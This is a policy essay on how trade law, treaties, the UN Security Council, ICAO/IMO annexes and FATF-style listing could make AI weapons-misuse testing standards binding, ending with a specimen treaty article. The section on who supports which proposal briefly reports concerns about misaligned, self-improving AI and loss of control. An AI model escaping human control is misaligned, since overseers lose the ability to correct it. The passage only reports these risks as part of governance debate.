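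*EC–Sardines* (2002) is the leading case on this duty. A European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. Peru exported a related Pacific fish, which an international food standard allowed sellers to call sardines if they added a word such as "Pacific". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru because the regulation contradicted the standard. The duty applied even though the regulation was older than the WTO agreement. Governments might therefore have to revisit existing AI laws once ISO and IEC publish a standard. However, the Appellate Body also required Peru to prove that the international standard was effective and appropriate, which helps a country that wants AI rules stricter than the international standard.

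*US–Tuna II* (2012) limits which texts count as international standards. Mexico challenged American rules on "dolphin-safe" labels and relied on the definition in a regional agreement. The Appellate Body decided that the definition was not an international standard, because countries could join the agreement only by invitation. ISO should pass this test. A standard written by the G7 or by the network of government AI institutes would probably fail it, unless they let every WTO member join. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates a small group of like-minded countries as fast and expert but low in legitimacy, and its standards would probably carry less weight in trade law as a result.

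Trade law has a large gap, though, because it governs how countries regulate but does not require them to regulate. A country with no AI rules therefore does not violate it.

The agreement may not cover most AI systems, because it applies to products and not to services. A model built into a robot is probably part of a product, but a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers looks like a service. WTO members have never settled how to classify downloaded software, so it is unclear whether the agreement covers open-weight models. The separate agreement on services gives international standards much less weight. They are one consideration in judging certain national rules, and only in sectors that a country has promised to open.

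Governments can also invoke the security exception in the WTO's main agreement on goods, which lets a state take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in connection with nuclear materials, the arms trade, war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of this exception to restrict transit from Ukraine, but held that panels may check whether an emergency exists. The United States maintains that each state decides for itself. The general risk of terrorism may not count as such an emergency, and lawyers disagree about whether the exception extends to the agreement on technical barriers. A government could try to use the exception to defend a stricter weapons test, but also to shut out a rival's models.

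Even a successful complaint may achieve little. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked appointments. A government that loses can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved, unless both sides have joined an alternative arrangement. Trade law is most useful for aligning the tests of countries that already want to regulate.

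### A treaty with a technical annex

The best precedent for a treaty is the 1991 convention on marking plastic explosives. On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Airport equipment often missed plastic explosives like the one in this bomb. In June 1989 the Security Council urged the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, to work on making them detectable. That September, another bomb killed all 170 people on a French airliner over Niger.

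States signed the convention in Montreal on 1 March 1991. Each party must ban the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives in its territory and stop people from moving them across its borders. To mark an explosive, the manufacturer adds a chemical that detectors can find. Parties had to use up, mark or destroy most civilian stocks of unmarked explosives within three years, and military and police stocks within 15.

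A technical annex defines the explosives covered and lists the accepted chemicals with a minimum concentration for each. A commission of 15 to 19 experts follows technical developments and recommends changes. ICAO's Council appoints the experts from the parties' nominees. The experts try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority.

ICAO's Council then notifies the parties of a proposed change. If fewer than five object in writing within 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days later for every party that did not object. If five or more object, the proposal goes back to the experts. Governments do not have to ratify each change, which is the main attraction of this procedure for AI.

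The convention entered into force in June 1998 and has more than 150 parties. Its amendment procedure has worked. ICAO used it in the early 2000s to remove one chemical from the list, and in 2005 to raise the minimum concentration of another tenfold. The convention's effect on terrorism is harder to judge. Manufacturers now mark their products, but many later attackers, including those who bombed London in 2005, made their own explosives. The convention has no inspectors and no penalty for a state that breaks it.

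An AI treaty could copy this structure. The main articles would require states to stop developers from releasing untested systems, and the annex would cite a dated edition of an ISO/IEC standard. When SC 42 revised the standard, the treaty's own experts would decide whether to recommend the new edition, so ISO's members could not change the treaty by themselves.

The numbers would need adjusting for an AI treaty. The waiting periods of 90 and 180 days total about nine months, which is long enough for a test of AI to become useless. Five objections are about 3 percent of 150 parties, but they would be a quarter of the parties if the treaty began with 20. The right to stay out of a change is also more dangerous for AI. One small country keeping the old list of chemicals has little effect, but a harder AI test loses most of its value if the country with the most capable models rejects it.

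Entry into force is another difficulty. The explosives convention needed 35 states, including at least five that produced plastic explosives. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify it, and it has still not entered into force. An AI treaty that named both the United States and China would let either country block it, but a treaty without them would not cover most of the leading developers.

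*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes starting with a general convention and adding protocols on particular subjects. A protocol on public safety could require licensing of higher-risk AI based on common safety standards. This approach suits subjects on which states agree about little, but a state could join the convention and never accept the protocol. A single narrow treaty looks better for terrorist misuse, since almost no government defends such misuse. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly proposed to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways for states to verify compliance.

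### The Security Council

The Security Council can bind all 193 UN members under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, whether or not they have signed a treaty on the subject. It has already used this power to require general laws against terrorism. Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, ordered states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and deny terrorists a safe haven. Resolution 1540 (2004) ordered them to adopt "appropriate effective" laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, and to control related materials.

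Resolution 1540 might already apply to some AI. Its definition of "related materials" includes any technology on a national control list that someone could use to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a state put a dangerous model on its list, it could argue that the resolution obliged it to control the model. But other states would not have to list the same model, and the resolution does not cover conventional bombs or cyberattacks, or name any technical standard. Each government would therefore largely decide for itself which models to control and what standard to apply. Nilsson similarly describes nuclear security as "a solely national responsibility" despite the treaties on it.

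Resolution 2396 (2017) comes closer to what an AI standard would need. The Council decided that states must develop the ability to collect and analyse airline booking data to find terrorists, "in furtherance of" ICAO's standards. ICAO's rules on this data were still limited, so the resolution also urged ICAO to write a proper standard, which it adopted in June 2020. The binding duty came two and a half years before most of the technical text. The UN also had to set up a programme to help states build the systems.

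The Security Council could similarly order states to have AI systems tested for whether they would help terrorists with weapons, and refer them to ISO and IEC for the method. To bind states, the resolution would have to say that the Council "decides" they must do this. In 2005 the Council only "strongly urged" states to follow the international standards on terrorist financing, which did not bind them.

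Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. Their speeches on 23 September 2026, at the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, were not promising. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that France's foreign minister called for common rules within the UN and that Britain's foreign secretary said the benefits of AI depended on having regulation in place. China's ambassador asked for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

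A binding resolution therefore looks very unlikely for now, but a mass-casualty attack using AI could change that within days, as the 2001 attacks did. The Council would then be better off citing a finished standard than improvising its own text.

The UN's counter-terrorism texts of 2026 are much weaker. In July, the General Assembly asked states to consider measures against terrorists' use of AI, but its resolution is only a recommendation. The Security Council was due to adopt a presidential statement in September, according to Global Issues. That statement would need the agreement of all 15 members and would not bind states either. Texts like these can still help lead to a treaty. In 1989, the Council also only urged action on explosives, and states agreed on a treaty less than two years later.

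Many states object to the Council acting as a legislator. During the debates on Resolution 1540, India complained that the Council was taking on treaty-making powers it did not have under the Charter. On this view, the Council should respond to particular crises, and states should agree permanent rules in treaties that they can refuse to sign. The Council's defenders answer that terrorists can exploit even one country without rules, and that treaties take years.

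That defence is fairly strong for a general ban on helping terrorists obtain weapons, but weaker for a detailed technical standard. If the Council ordered states to follow the latest edition of an ISO standard, a committee vote could change every state's legal obligations. If it cited a specific edition, each update would need another resolution and risk a veto. The Council would do better to impose a duty to test and let states choose among recognised methods.

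### ICAO, IMO and rules that states may refuse

ICAO's standards, set out in annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944, bind states unless they opt out. A state that cannot or will not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. An ISO/IEC standard can gain worldwide effect through these annexes. One annex requires passports to follow an ICAO specification, which relies on ISO/IEC standards for features such as the chip.

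The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a similar procedure. After the attacks of 2001, governments used it to adopt security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, which took effect in July 2004.

| Rules | Who adopts a change | What stops it | Who can stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic explosives annex | ICAO's Council proposes it on the experts' advice | Objections from five parties | Any party that objects |
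| ICAO annexes | Two-thirds of ICAO's Council | Disapproval by a majority of member states | Any state that notifies a difference |
| IMO's main safety convention, technical chapters | Two-thirds of the parties voting | Objections from over a third of parties, or from parties with half the world's merchant tonnage | Any party that objects |

States seldom use these opt-outs to escape the rules entirely, because doing so hurts their trade. A port can turn away a ship that has no security certificate, even if the ship's home country never accepted the rules. Countries could likewise keep untested AI systems off their markets. That would work well against a company that sells subscriptions, but badly against open-weight models.

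IMO's tonnage rule is worth considering for AI because it gives weight to the countries whose industry the rules affect. An AI treaty could count computing capacity instead of shipping tonnage. The United States could then probably block any change alone, but it may not agree to join without that power.

### FATF and pressure without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) operates without a treaty. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also writes the main standards against terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its recommendations. Teams of experts review each country, and FATF publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses.

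The lists work because banks treat customers from a listed country as risky. FATF named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative in 2000 and 2001, and by October 2006 all of them had changed their laws enough to come off the list. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the milder "grey list" reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

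A similar body for AI could list countries that let developers release powerful systems without testing them. It would need something to fill the role of the banks, and advanced computer chips are the best candidate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency that would certify national rules, and a chips agreement under which countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear-related goods has six to 59 manufacturers.

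Belfield acknowledges that the proposal assumes AI progress will continue to depend mainly on computing power. A specialised biology model may need few chips, and China increasingly makes its own chips.

Listing also tends to affect weaker countries most. FATF's 2016 review gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on who really owns companies, but FATF did not list it. Nigeria was on the grey list from February 2023 to October 2025. For AI, this would be a serious defect because the countries that matter most are the United States and China.

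### Who supports which proposal

In May 2026, OpenAI backed an international AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In June, it added that such a body should be able to coordinate a slowdown of frontier AI development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

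The G7 discussed common standards at its summit in France that month, where leaders met executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that followed them. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) adds that analysts at the Brookings Institution urged the G7 to accept the industry's offer only if the agreement was enforceable. Offering access to AI is a gentler incentive than a blacklist, but a country whose hospitals relied on American models would find it hard to refuse the forum's rules.

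On 9 September, Lehane (2026) argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the United States had to establish credible standards at home before it could lead internationally. OpenAI's fuller call, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, followed on 21 September. It seeks a mechanism for complementary national and international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead.

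This call might not produce a standard on terrorism. *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (The News International, 2026) reports that it covers AI systems that improve themselves, and *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) presents it as a plan for dealing with misaligned AI. On 23 September, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio described three major threats to the Security Council: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Altman, who spoke next, saw only the last two as main dangers, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). But he did want common standards for testing capabilities, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, and these could include weapons tests.

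Some governments want to go further. Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed its demands for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight.

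The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine states and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November, is the most relevant text for terrorism. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with common technical standards and a particular focus on dangerous misuse, including cyber and CBRN. They also promise strict compliance with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This could include an ISO/IEC standard if a competent national authority recognised it.

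However, the declaration is not a treaty, and neither the American nor the Chinese government signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not. A more ambitious campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), asked governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, no agreement appears close.

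### The United States and China

In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His position makes it very hard to create a world agency or pass a Security Council resolution under his administration. An ISO/IEC standard is easier for the United States to accept, because each government can decide whether to adopt it. NIST's draft guidance on uplift could also supply much of the standard's text.

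China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, agreed to found on 16 July. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founding text is a treaty and that the headquarters will be in Shanghai. If this organisation and a US-led forum each adopted their own weapons tests, developers would face two sets of rules, and governments would struggle to compare the results. Both could instead refer to the same ISO/IEC text.

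Some signs suggest that the United States and China could agree on something narrow. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They would need to agree on which incidents to report, and it would be sensible to include attempts to misuse AI for weapons.

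Experts from different states agree more than their governments do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors came from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and BSI, among others, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance where the consequences could be severe. It also calls for comparable evaluations and ways to verify safety commitments. The report does not represent any government's position, but none of its recommendations conflicts with an ISO/IEC testing standard.

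### States with little say in the drafting

Countries without leading AI developers have good reasons to be wary of binding rules. Few of their experts sit on SC 42, and FATF has already judged them by standards that others wrote. They also want access to the technology. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, and that equitable access was a prominent theme.

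This helps to explain the appeal of China's organisation. Its founders include ten African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The Paris Declaration has one African signatory, Sierra Leone.

Many governments lack the capacity to carry out the tests. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Trade law already allows for such gaps. Under Article 12.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, developing countries are not expected to use international standards unsuited to their needs. A broad exemption would be risky for AI because a developer could move to an exempt country. It would be better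 to let poorer countries rely on tests done elsewhere and to pay for their experts to take part.

These countries also have a strong interest in the rules. Boko Haram's victims are mostly Nigerian, although no Nigerian company made the chatbots its fighters used.

### A specimen treaty article

A treaty that took account of these problems might include the following provisions. The figures are illustrations.

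> Each Party shall prohibit anyone from releasing, from its territory or to users in it, any AI system that exceeds the thresholds in Annex A and has not passed the tests in the edition of the standard listed in Annex B. Any Party may test a system available to the public in its territory, and may require the Party where the developer is based to investigate a failure within 30 days. A commission of 18 experts, half of them from developing countries, shall recommend changes to Annex B. A change takes effect 90 days after notification unless a third of the Parties object within the first 45 days. If a change takes effect, any Party that objected to it shall continue to apply the previous edition. Changes to Annex A require ratification. This treaty enters into force when 25 states have joined, including three whose developers have released systems above the thresholds.

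The right to test a foreign system addresses a common objection to AI treaties, that compliance is hard to verify. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can physically examine aircraft and nuclear plants, while companies train frontier models inside data centres with little outside visibility. Martin and Kelly (2026), however, argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited. The problem is smaller for terrorism, because released products matter most there. A government that suspected a foreign chatbot of helping with weapons could open an ordinary account and test the chatbot with its own secret questions. This would miss models that a company offered only to selected customers, and a pass would mean little if the company recognised the account.

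The words "or to users in it" would let the treaty begin without the United States and China. If Britain, Canada, France, Japan and 21 other states joined, American and Chinese developers would have to pass the tests before selling to customers there. Most would probably release the tested version everywhere, since keeping two versions costs money. But they could still release an untested version elsewhere, and a company that cared little about those markets could ignore the treaty.
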